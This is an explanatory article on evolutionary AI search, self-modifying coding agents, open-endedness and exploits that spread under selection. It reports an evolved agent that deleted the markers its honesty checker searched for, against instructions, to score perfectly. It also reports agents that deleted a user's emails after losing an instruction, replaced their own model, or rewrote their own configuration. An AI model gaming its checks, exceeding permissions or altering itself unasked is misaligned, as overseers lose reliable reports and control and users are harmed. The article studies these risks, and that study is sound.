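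For some problems this hardly matters, because people can check the answer without understanding the program that found it. Anyone can confirm that the 48-step method is correct by multiplying it out. Software that has to handle new inputs every day is harder to check. When AlphaEvolve sped up a widely used part of language models by 32%, its developers tested the new code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input. Such checks take skilled labour, and the search can produce code much faster than people can review it. Klarna's run tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks, and its engineers say it found "deep architectural rewrites no engineer would have tried".

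Developers can make evolved programs easier to review by selecting for simplicity. FunSearch favours shorter programs when it chooses parents, and AlphaEvolve can use a language model's grade for simplicity as an extra score. Reviewers can also read the edits that led to the winning program one at a time, which is practical when there are only four or six. But much of the evolved code at Klarna and elsewhere trains neural networks. Reading that code shows how a network learns but not what it has learned, which is stored in its weights.

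## What happens when AI agents rewrite their own code?

AlphaEvolve improves other programs but does not change its own code. A self-evolving agent makes lasting changes to its own code, memory, tools or weights. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an extreme version, the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved mathematically that the change is beneficial. Nobody knows how to produce such proofs for realistic AI systems. For example, a tool for running tests might help an agent with one project and hinder it on another, and nobody can derive these effects from the agent's code.

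In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used experiments instead of a proof to judge whether a change was an improvement. Their system lets a coding agent edit its own code, tests the result on programming tasks, and keeps every version that still works, so that later versions can be built from any of them.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

The agent consists of a language model and the Python code around it, which gives the model instructions and tools. The first agent was deliberately simple. It had one tool for running commands and another for editing files, and the editing tool could only show or overwrite a whole file.

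Each cycle starts by drawing parents at random from the archive of working agents. An agent's chance of selection is proportional to a weight that depends on α, the share of test tasks it solved, and *n*, the number of working children it already has:

weight = 1/(1 + *e*^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

The first factor favours agents with high scores and the second favours agents with few children. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves only 30% but has no children has a weight of 0.12 × 1 = 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent. Every agent without a perfect score has some chance of becoming a parent.

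A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then reads the parent's code and the record of a task the parent failed, and writes a request for one general improvement, such as a more precise editing tool. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, and the modified version becomes its child.

Testing a child on 60 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, cost about $350, so the researchers tested in stages. They first gave each child ten tasks to check whether it could still edit code. If it could, it got 50 more. A child that solved over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranked in the archive's top two got another 140. Any child that could still edit code joined the archive, even if it did worse than its parent. On SWE-bench, about half of the children could, and the system discarded the rest.

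### What 80 cycles achieved

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. A leading open-source agent that people had built on the same language model solved 51.0% of those tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view selected lines of a file, replace an exact piece of text, and make several attempts at a task before a model picked the best one.

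Current models far exceed these scores, so the result is now mainly of interest for how the improvement came about. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot, search tasks only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent writes every modification | 39.0 | 28.0 |
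| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The archive made the largest difference. Without it, a single bad edit handicaps every later agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, and a system that always built on the top scorer would probably have abandoned them.

The system gained 30 percentage points on SWE-bench. When the first agent wrote every modification, the system still gained 19, so most of the improvement didn't require agents to get better at improving themselves. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents write the later modifications, added the other 11 points, and 10 on Polyglot. Each version ran for the same number of cycles, but their budgets differed. A full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while a run without self-improvement or without the archive cost about $10,000.

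Some of the measured gain was also specific to the tasks used in the search. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of those tasks but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The SWE-bench figure may be somewhat inflated for the same reason, since the tasks used to measure it also helped select the best agent.

To see whether the improvements were general, the researchers ran the evolved agents with different language models. On SWE-bench, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the first agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. On Polyglot, the evolved code raised the scores of two Claude models by only about one percentage point each. The researchers also tested each evolved agent on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored only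 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from the first agent's 20.0%. The evolved tools therefore helped with tasks other than those used to select them, but how much they helped depended on the model and the type of work.

The system could rewrite the agent's tools, instructions and workflow. It could not change the language model's weights, the tests, the archive's rules, the formula for choosing parents, or the step in which o1 decided what to improve. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that later versions might also retrain the model, which would need far more computing power.

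### Editing the editor

The Darwin Gödel Machine is built on the assumption that an agent which gets better at its tasks also gets better at modifying itself. This is reasonable when the tasks involve programming, since self-modification is also programming. But an agent that learns to write better poems won't necessarily get better at editing its own code.

In *Hyperagents*, first released in March 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed the fixed step that chose improvements. A hyperagent is one program with two parts. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent edits both the task agent and itself. The first meta agent received almost no guidance beyond an instruction to modify any part of the code. It could change prompts, tools, memory, error handling and the way it planned later changes. The researchers fixed the language model, the tests and their data, the number of cycles and,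 in the main experiments, the way parents were chosen. They say they did this for safety, to prevent gaming of the tests, and to keep runs comparable.

Hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, about as much as the original system. The researchers then evolved agents for two other jobs at once. One was to read a research paper and predict whether a conference had accepted it, and the other was to write the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median scores over five runs, on tasks not used in the search. A perfect score for paper review would be 1.

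| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unadapted | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents, first meta agent writes every modification | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The scores of zero make the improvement in paper review look larger than it was. The first agent failed because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and accepting nearly every paper would have scored about 0.5. An existing human-designed reviewing agent scored 0.630. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant on either job, but they matched it without anyone rewriting the system for each new job.

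In the robot task, agents practised by writing rewards for walking forward, then were tested on writing a reward that would raise the robot's body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that trained the robot to jump, while the hand-adapted system often wrote rewards that only trained it to stand tall.

### Did the agents get better at improving?

To test this directly, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on paper review and robotics and had them grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the meta agent and let it make up to 50 new task agents. The best of these reached a median accuracy of 0.630, while the best from the original meta agent scored 0.0. Transferring only the evolved meta agent gave an improvement of 0.620, and transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. The skill that carried over was therefore mostly in the meta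 agent, which does the editing.

The evolved meta agents had built a record of past scores and a written memory. According to the notes from one run, generation 55 reviewed papers too harshly and generation 66 overcorrected, accepting 94% of them. The next edit set clearer grounds for rejection. Another hyperagent added a check that flagged when nearly all its answers were the same.

This advantage shrank when the original agent had more time and could also modify its meta agent. After 200 cycles, it scored 0.610 on mathematics grading, while agents that started from the transferred version scored 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evolved editing skills seem to have saved time more than they raised the final score. Progress in the experiments also levelled off within a few hundred cycles, and the researchers say their results don't establish self-accelerating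 improvement.

In a side experiment, hyperagents could rewrite the rule for choosing parents. Starting from random choice, every run soon produced a version of a well-known formula that balances picking high-scoring options against picking ones tried less often. With these rewritten rules, the average score on paper review and robotics was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the human-written rule. These differences were not statistically significant.

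A component stays fixed only as long as the agent cannot change it. In September 2026 the security company Irregular reported that an AI agent doing maintenance work had replaced its own underlying model without being asked.

### Predicting an edit before testing it

Most of the cost of running these systems comes from testing edits that turn out to be useless. *Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, October 2026) adds a forecaster to hyperagents. This program uses a language model to predict how a proposed edit would turn out on each task. If the predicted score is lower than the parent agent's actual score, the meta agent receives the forecast and can revise its edit once. The system then tests the resulting child agent regardless of the forecast.

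The forecaster evolves too. Every five generations, the meta agent writes a new version, which makes predictions for the next five edits. The new version replaces the old one only if it predicts task results more accurately and the overall score at least as accurately. The meta agent cannot change that rule, so each new forecaster has to pass a fixed test on results that did not exist when the meta agent wrote it.

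On Polyglot, the best score found so far averaged 0.306 over a 40-generation run with the forecaster and 0.210 without it, a 46% advantage. Forecasting uses computing power, and the advantage fell to about 11% when both systems had the same token budget. On 166 tasks not used in the search, agents evolved with the forecaster improved on the first agent's solve rate by 13.25 percentage points, compared with 5.42 points for those evolved without it. The model weights, evaluators and parent selection again stayed fixed, and the forecaster predicted only task performance.

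### When the score was about honesty

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper includes one experiment that selected agents for something closer to safety. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet's input grew very long, its output sometimes included false claims that it had used a tool. In one case, it printed convincing results showing that six tests had passed, but it had never run them.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the system for 150 cycles with a score that rewarded agents for preventing the model from imitating tool use. Real uses of a tool left special markers in the record, and a checking program searched the model's ordinary text for copies of them, which would show imitation. The maximum score was 2, and each agent faced only three tasks.

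One agent scored 1.67 through real improvements, including a step that deleted descriptions of tool use that had not happened. Another removed the markers that the checking program looked for, against explicit instructions. It reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications to its lineage, so anyone choosing the final agent by score alone would have chosen it, even though the underlying problem remained.

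The agents could not see the checking code while they modified themselves. Gaming was more common when they could see it, so hiding the code reduced gaming but did not prevent it. The edit was easy to understand because the system records every change in a lineage. A reviewer who compared the second agent with its parent would have seen that the markers were gone.

### Learning from harmless tasks

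The main experiments on the Darwin Gödel Machine and hyperagents selected agents for task performance. Both teams confined the agents to isolated environments, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues found no harmful behaviour when they monitored the code changes. But that finding is little evidence of whether an evolved agent would be more willing than the first one to carry out a harmful request.

Better evidence comes from agents that change only their memory, not the model's weights. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that save short lessons from completed tasks. For each new task, the agent retrieves the three most relevant lessons and adds them to the model's instructions.

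The agents first built up memories from harmless web or household tasks. The researchers then gave them harmful tasks and measured the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent behaved unsafely. They compared each agent with the same model before it had any memories. The BrowserART and Agent-SafetyBench benchmarks tested web agents, and SafeAgentBench tested household agents.

| Model | BrowserART (%) | Agent-SafetyBench (%) | SafeAgentBench (%) |
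|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0 → 50.0 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0 → 23.0 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0 → 61.0 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39.0 → 53.0 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.0 → 76.0 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.0 → 73.0 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 → 77.0 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

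The rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of the increases are small, but such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

Longer instructions can also make language models less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra description of the same length. On BrowserART, GPT-4o's attack success rate was 37% with no memories, 51% with memories it had collected as it worked, and 38% with the extra description. The other models showed much the same pattern, which means the content of the memories was responsible.

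The lessons were about how to complete tasks. A household agent might have learned how to light a stove or to open a cupboard before putting something inside. Each lesson was harmless in itself, but none gave an example of when to refuse. Retrieving more lessons at a time made GPT-4o less safe.

When agents added memories while working, most of the increase came early, and no model returned to its original level. Safety continued to decline in the runs that lasted about 800 steps.

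### Drift, forgetting or competence?

If an agent that retrains itself stops refusing dangerous requests, the cause may be ordinary forgetting, as in some models fine-tuned by evolution strategies. Forgetting cannot explain the results of Zhao and colleagues, because the weights in their experiments never changed. For the same reason, clearing the agent's memory should restore the original agent, while restoring an agent after retraining is much harder.

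Some of the increase comes from agents becoming more competent. An agent can fail to carry out a harmful request because it refuses, or because it writes its commands in a format the environment can't read. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories turned a safe response into an unsafe one. On BrowserART, the main cause in 0% to 17% of these cases, depending on the model, was that the memories corrected the agent's formatting. On the household benchmark, the range was 18% to 39%, with the highest share for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In those cases, the agent may have become better able to do harm without becoming more willing. It is still more dangerous in practice, but the distinction matters when choosing between teaching it to refuse and limiting what it can do.

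In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of changes, with agents that evolved their weights, memory, tools or workflow. They found problems with all four. Agents became less safe as they accumulated memories, and some introduced security flaws when they made and reused tools. A flaw in a tool is an ordinary programming mistake, rather than forgetting or a change in willingness, and it persists because the agent keeps the tool.

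Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, a survey from September 2026, illustrate the importance of what an agent keeps with two coding agents that find the same way around a permission check. One uses it once and retains nothing. The other saves it as a skill, gets a high score for the task, and uses it again. The survey has no experiment comparing evolved agents with fixed ones, but it sets out what such an experiment should measure. For a type of risk *r*, the effect of one update is:

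Δ*r* = *r*(after the update) − *r*(before the update)

The tests and the environment must be the same before and after an update. If an agent fails 20% of a fixed set of safety tests before an update and 26% afterwards, the measured risk has risen by six percentage points. If the tests also became harder, that may explain some or all of the increase. A newly discovered fault may have existed before the update, so developers need to keep old versions and test those too. Incident counts can also mislead, because an agent that does twice as much work has twice as many chances to fail.

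*Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies similar controls to agents whose code changes. It uses the same program to write every edit, so if an agent starts or stops respecting limits on its actions, researchers can trace the change to the version that selection kept.

### Can selection keep an agent safe?

Selecting agents only by the tasks they complete may favour an agent that ignores permissions. Gong and colleagues recommend adding security checks to the selection step to reject unsafe versions, however well they perform. Engineers already use such constraints in evolutionary algorithms, for example to reject a bridge design that is cheap but too weak.

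None of these studies shows that such checks prevent safety drift in self-evolving agents. The hallucination experiment comes closest, but it produced a partial solution and an agent that disabled the measurement. It also tested only one narrow fault on three tasks. An agent's willingness to help with a crime is harder to test, because testers have to anticipate many kinds of request.

Zhao and colleagues controlled which memories agents kept, rather than which agents survived, as the agents encountered both harmful and harmless tasks. Agents that kept memories of carrying out harmful tasks became less safe. Keeping memories of refusing such tasks largely prevented the rise in attack success, even when agents also kept memories of carrying them out. But the agents then refused too often and completed fewer harmless tasks. A selection score that counted only refusals could also favor agents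 that refuse too often, since an agent that refused everything would pass.

Researchers could directly test the effect of safety checks in the selection step by running the same self-evolving system twice from the same starting agent, once with the checks and once without. They would then compare the final agents on harmful requests that neither run had used, and on harmless ones to detect excessive refusal. For systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine, they would have to repeat each run several times, because one lucky or unlucky edit can affect every later generation.

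## What is open-endedness, and how unpredictable are its products?

Most evolutionary algorithms run for a few days at most before they settle on a solution or get stuck, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years. Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017), in an essay for O'Reilly, call this difference one of the great mysteries of modern science, because the algorithms already contain the textbook ingredients of evolution. They call the missing property open-endedness.

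Early attempts to reproduce open-endedness were mostly artificial worlds of self-copying digital creatures, such as Tierra. One of these worlds, Geb, passed the strictest statistical test of open-ended evolution then available. But people who watched these worlds saw little of interest beyond creatures learning to chase each other or grow faster. So researchers began to argue about what open-endedness means.

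### New, but learnable

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it in terms of an observer who sees a system's products in order and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products, and let E stand for the average over chance. A system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

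Novelty: for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Learnability: for every *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Novelty means that if the observer stops learning, there is always a later product that is harder to predict. Learnability means that the more the observer has seen, the easier any particular future product is to predict.

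A television showing random static is learnable at first, while the viewer works out how often each shade appears. After that, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones, so the static isn't novel. If someone keeps switching the set to arbitrary new channels, the viewer keeps seeing new things, but earlier channels don't help predict the next one, so the sequence isn't learnable. A research laboratory's output can be both novel and learnable to a student elsewhere, if its papers become more surprising but reading the old ones helps the student predict the new ones.

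The conditions also admit systems that nobody would call inventive. Suppose a counter goes up or down by one at each toss of a coin, and the observer's error is the squared difference between the guess and the result. After *t* tosses, the best guess for toss *T* is the counter's latest value, which gives an average error of *T* − *t*. After 4 tosses, the error is 6 for toss 10 and 8 for toss 12, so values further ahead are harder to predict. After 7 tosses, the error for toss 10 has fallen to 3, so predictions improve with more observations. The counter meets both conditions forever. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) maintains that the field still has no rigorous definition of open-endedness.

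Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on who is watching and for how long. Successive versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played moves that were new to expert players, who improved by studying them. A perfect player would have found nothing new, while an average player could not have learned much from such unusual play. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained on billions of variants of simulated 3D games, gained new abilities for about a month before its progress began to level off. Hughes and colleagues don't count language models trained on a fixed dataset as open-ended, because an observer could eventually learn to predict that data.

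### Searching without a goal

Ordinary algorithms stop partly because their goal can mislead them. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call problems where this happens deceptive, and give the example of a woven finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push your fingers together, which a score that rewards separating them would penalise.

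Their alternative, novelty search, ignores the goal and rewards candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones:

novelty = average distance to the *k* most similar behaviours seen so far

They tested it by evolving neural networks that steered a simulated robot through a maze. They defined a robot's behaviour as the place where it finished. With *k* = 3, a robot that finishes 2, 3 and 4 units from its three nearest predecessors scores 3. A robot that finishes in a crowded dead end, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 units from its nearest predecessors, scores 0.2. The first robot is more likely to reproduce, even if it finished further from the exit.

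The rival algorithm rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit in a straight line. This was deceptive because some dead ends were very close to the exit. Each method had 40 runs on each maze:

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | Solved in every run, after 56,334 tests on average | Solved in every run, after 18,274 tests on average |
| Hard | Solved in 3 runs | Solved in 39 runs |

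On the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked about as well as choosing parents at random. Novelty search did much better because it didn't keep rewarding returns to the same dead ends. In another experiment, novelty search evolved two-legged robots that walked significantly further than those bred for distance.

Novelty search still depends on human judgment, since someone must decide which differences count. Comparing robots by where they finished worked well in a walled maze, where the robots eventually ran out of new places except those near the exit. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could count as novel by wandering ever further outside, and the method rarely found the exit.

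### A champion for every type

Novelty search can find a new way of walking without then improving it. MAP-Elites, introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015), searches for the best solution of each type. It is a quality-diversity method, and AlphaEvolve uses a similar idea to keep its database varied.

The user chooses a measure of performance, such as a walking robot's speed, and a few features that define the types of design, such as height and weight. The algorithm divides the features into a grid and fills some cells with random designs. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its design, and tests the copy. The mutated design takes the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

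Here is a small grid, with speeds in metres per second and arrows showing what changed after two steps:

| | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall | 1.2 | 0.9 | empty → 0.3 |
| Short | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 → 0.8 |

In the first step, the algorithm mutated the tall, medium-weight robot. The child was short and heavy, with a speed of 0.8, so it replaced the robot with a speed of 0.6. In the second step, a child of the fastest robot was tall and heavy. It was the slowest on the grid, but the algorithm kept it because its cell was empty. An algorithm that kept only the fastest robots might have discarded both children and missed any better designs that could later descend from them.

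The grid also shows how height and weight affect speed, which a single winner would not. But the user chose its rows and columns, so the algorithm can fill the grid without adding a new kind of feature.

### Problems that evolve with their solutions

In nature, organisms create new problems for one another. For example, trees with high leaves made long necks useful. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, by Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), presents an algorithm that invents challenges while solving them. Each challenge is an obstacle course paired with a simulated two-legged walker.

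POET makes new courses by mutating old ones, for instance by widening a gap or raising a stump. It rejects courses that are too easy or too hard for the current walkers and favours those unlike earlier ones. An evolution strategy trains each walker on its own course. POET also occasionally tries the walkers on each other's courses, and a walker that does better than a course's current walker replaces it. Some walkers learned to cross courses that walkers trained directly on them could not, because they had learned useful skills on other courses.

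The original POET described each course with only a few settings, so it would run out of new problems once its walkers had mastered every combination. *Enhanced POET* (2020) used small evolved networks to draw the landscape instead, which allowed far more varied terrain, but the task was still walking over obstacles.

Language models widen the range of possible tasks because they can write new ones as code, and some systems also use them to judge which tasks are interesting. Other systems evolve programs that compete. In January 2026, researchers at Sakana AI and MIT described Digital Red Queen, which evolves programs for Core War, a 1980s game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to crash one another. In each round, a language model writes and mutates candidates, and the system searches for one that can beat the winners of all earlier rounds, so the set of opponents grows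 with each round.

Over many rounds, the winners got better at beating human-written programs they had never faced. Winners from separate runs also became more alike in behavior, though not in code. That suggests they were converging on one good general strategy. If they reached it, there would be little left to discover, so even an arms race without a fixed goal may stop producing anything new.

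### Does superhuman AI need open-endedness?

Hughes and colleagues argue that AI would need open-endedness to surpass people at a wide range of tasks, because it would have to make discoveries. People make discoveries by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the results. Books and papers record the results but seldom the whole process, so a model is unlikely to learn that process from a fixed collection of text. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) cites a related argument that if intelligence is a form of search, a suitable open-ended search should keep becoming more generally capable.

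This argument is weaker than the word "essential" suggests. Hughes and colleagues accept that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, and doubt only that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. Searches with fixed goals can also exceed what people have achieved, as AlphaEvolve did on some mathematical problems. Many such searches together might surpass people across a wide range of tasks, even if each search eventually stopped.

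The best reply is that people still have to choose the problems, how to describe them and how to test the answers. *Beyond Fixed Representations* treats the ability to revise these choices as the mark of open-ended discovery. But a system could gain that ability without meeting the formal definition. If its work became too advanced for people to follow, it would still be superhuman but would fail the learnability condition for human observers. So open-endedness in the formal sense may matter less for building superhuman AI than for people's ability to learn from it and supervise it.

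### Why the products are hard to predict

Random variation is one source of unpredictability. On the medium maze, novelty search needed 18,274 tests on average, with a standard deviation of 20,447, so a single run might be much shorter or longer. With 40 runs, the standard error of the average is 20,447/√40, or about 3,200. Repeated runs therefore make the average predictable, but not the length of the next run. In a closed simulation, researchers can save the random-number settings and replay a run exactly.

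Another source is sensitivity to history, where early accidents affect everything that follows. For example, suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue one. You draw a ball at random, put it back with another of the same colour, and repeat. The share of red balls eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. If you copy the urn many times when it holds 90 red balls and 10 blue ones, and keep drawing from each copy, nearly all the copies settle between 84% and 96% red, because the early draws have largely decided the outcome.

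*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) proposes the same test for open-ended systems. Researchers would run a system for a while, make several copies, and continue each with different random numbers. If the copies reach similar results but runs started from scratch do not, the shared history mattered. Repeating the test at different stages would show when the important accidents happened.

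Such tests can measure sensitivity to history, and designers may be able to reduce it, for instance by keeping a varied archive. But the tests can't show which path a system will take when it can run only once among people who react to it, as in a market or an online community. How much history matters also varies between systems. The winners in Core War became more alike in behaviour, while the evidence from biological evolution is mixed.

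The hardest case is a product outside the categories its makers thought to test. *TerraLingua* (2026), which reports on a simulated society of language-model agents, notes that most definitions of open-endedness require researchers to choose in advance what to measure. Open-ended systems can produce novelty that those measurements miss, and safety tests can miss it for the same reason.

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, describe a case in which a user told OpenClaw, an agent that can act on a user's accounts, to ask before acting. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the record and dropped that instruction. The agent then began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. A short test of whether the agent obeyed instructions could have missed this failure, because the instruction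 would still have been in memory.

If 300 independent runs show no failures, the failure rate is probably below about 1%, since a system that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing them all. More passing runs would lower that limit, but only for failures the tests can detect. The limit also applies only to conditions like those tested, and an open-ended system keeps moving away from them.

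Better tests can still help. Once developers know that an agent can lose instructions, they can test it by deliberately filling its memory. They can also use quality-diversity methods to search for many different kinds of failure. But no test can prove that they have found every kind, so it also makes sense to limit the damage an agent can do. For example, withholding permission to delete emails prevents an agent from deleting them, whatever goes wrong with its instructions.

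### Control against creativity

Ecoffet and colleagues ask whether designers can make an open-ended system safe without making it less inventive. They imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever they like and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists study and who they may tell. The free society would probably discover more, including better weapons, while the controlled one might never find the ideas the technology depends on.

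The difficulty arises because designers influence an open-ended system so indirectly. In an ordinary search for a fast robot, they score each robot on its speed. With POET, they set the rules for making courses and replacing walkers, then see which skills appear. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this role to regulating an economy. A small change to the rules may have large, unintended effects.

History suggests that steering sometimes works. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and researchers bred tame foxes in about 30 generations. But the cane toads released in Australia to control a pest didn't control it, and they caused great ecological damage. Breeders could inspect each generation before choosing the next parents, which nobody could do with toads spreading across a continent.

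One proposed experiment would test control directly. A version of MAP-Elites would have to fill certain cells of its grid with good designs without ever finding good designs for a set of forbidden cells. This is hard because the algorithm usually has to test a design to determine which cell it belongs in. For example, if tall, heavy robots could damage the test track, the algorithm might still produce one by mutating a short robot. A program could predict each new design's features before the test, but its predictions would probably be least reliable for the most unusual designs.

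Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and say it is an open question whether creativity and control can be reconciled. Hughes and colleagues add that better steering would also make open-ended systems more useful. A system exploring all of mathematics, for example, could spend its time on obscure theorems that nobody wants.

### Safeguards that keep up

Sheth and colleagues first released their position paper in 2025 and presented a revised version at a leading machine-learning conference in July 2026. Their main argument is that an open-ended system may pass every safety test today and produce something unsafe next month, because it never stops changing. They expect alignment to drift in the same way, and point out that long chains of accidents make it hard to trace a failure to its cause or decide who is responsible. They also worry that new products could arrive faster than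 society can adapt to them.

The paper also claims that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two always makes the third worse. Its example is OpenClaw, which reportedly gained more than 300,000 users within 60 days. OpenClaw's public library grew to more than 5,400 add-on skills, and an audit of the library found 512 vulnerabilities. This shows that capabilities can grow faster than security, but the paper doesn't prove that the trade-off is unavoidable. The trade-off is real when checking takes scarce human time, but a better automatic test could catch more faults without slowing the search or making its products less original.

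Their remedies include:

- layered oversight, in which cheap monitors check everything and pass doubtful cases to stronger models or people
- limits on how far new behaviour may depart from behaviour known to be safe
- budgets for how complex or novel each product may be
- fixed rules, and restrictions on actions with serious consequences
- repeated testing and retraining as the system changes, including attempts to break the whole process
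- overseers that evolve alongside the system

If each new behaviour may differ by at most one unit from any previously approved behaviour, then after 100 rounds the system could be 100 units from where it started without breaking the rule. Developers would therefore also have to compare new versions with the original. An evolving overseer might recognise new kinds of failure, but it could drift too, so something more stable would have to check it.

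Sheth and colleagues present these remedies as research directions and have not tested them. They also discuss the view that groups of agents may learn to cooperate and regulate themselves, but argue that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a changing environment and that agents can also coordinate on harmful behaviour. They add that open-ended search can produce failures that are harder to predict, in response to those who see it as a way to make AI more robust.

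### Must a system act in the world to be dangerous?

The formal part of this argument applies to every open-ended system, because each one keeps producing things that are harder to predict. But these things aren't necessarily harmful. If POET invents an unexpected obstacle course, the worst likely result is some wasted computing. A surprising cap set is also harmless, and a short program can check whether it is valid.

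Sheth and colleagues say their main concern is agents built on language models, which also provide their most striking examples. The agent that deleted emails did so because it lost an instruction and carried on with its task, not through open-ended invention. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. That is closer to self-evolution, though the agent didn't need to produce endless novelty to cause a problem. Sheth and colleagues regard these cases as early signs of the risks, and place such agents between static models and fully open-ended systems.

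A system that cannot act can still cause harm if people use what it produces. A search for new molecules might find a poison, and an evolved program might contain a security flaw. In those cases, people can examine the product before using it, and the risk depends partly on whether they understand it. But an agent with access to email, money or its own configuration can do damage before anyone reviews its actions.

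The case for strict controls before deployment is therefore strongest for systems that act on their own, keep changing and can do things that are hard to undo. For a system confined to a simulation, it is enough at first to secure the simulation and check whatever leaves it. Ecoffet and colleagues warn that agents evolved in a simulation may fail in the real world. They suggest first testing the agents in a more accurate simulation, which would be much cheaper than building each evolved obstacle course by hand.

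## Why do evolved systems exploit the measures that select them?

An evolutionary algorithm can surprise its designers even when it has a fixed goal, because it copies whatever scores well. An inherited change that raises the score tends to spread, whether it improves the design or exploits a flaw in the measurement.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 carries an exploit that scores 110 while all the others score 100. Under proportional selection, a candidate's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. If the exploit's share of the population is *p*, its expected share in the next generation is:

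1.1*p*/(1 + 0.1*p*)

The exploit's share of the population grows to 1% after 25 generations, 10% after 50, 56% after 75 and 93% after 100. Many algorithms select more strongly than this. If an algorithm draws two candidates at random and keeps the one with the higher score, the size of the lead doesn't matter, and the same exploit makes up 98% of the population after 12 generations.

An exploit that exists in only one copy can still die out by luck. With a 10% advantage under proportional selection, it does so roughly 80% of the time. But a long search gives the same mutation many chances to happen again.

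Exploits are often easier to reach than real solutions. A simulated creature needs well-coordinated limbs to walk, but only a few changes in size to become taller.

Takeovers like this also happen when language models write the mutations. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) describes a search for programs that schedule transactions. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used the same exploit. The researchers later recounted the results using only programs that scheduled every transaction. They had to drop three runs because all the leading programs in those runs relied on the exploit.

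### Falling creatures and empty lists

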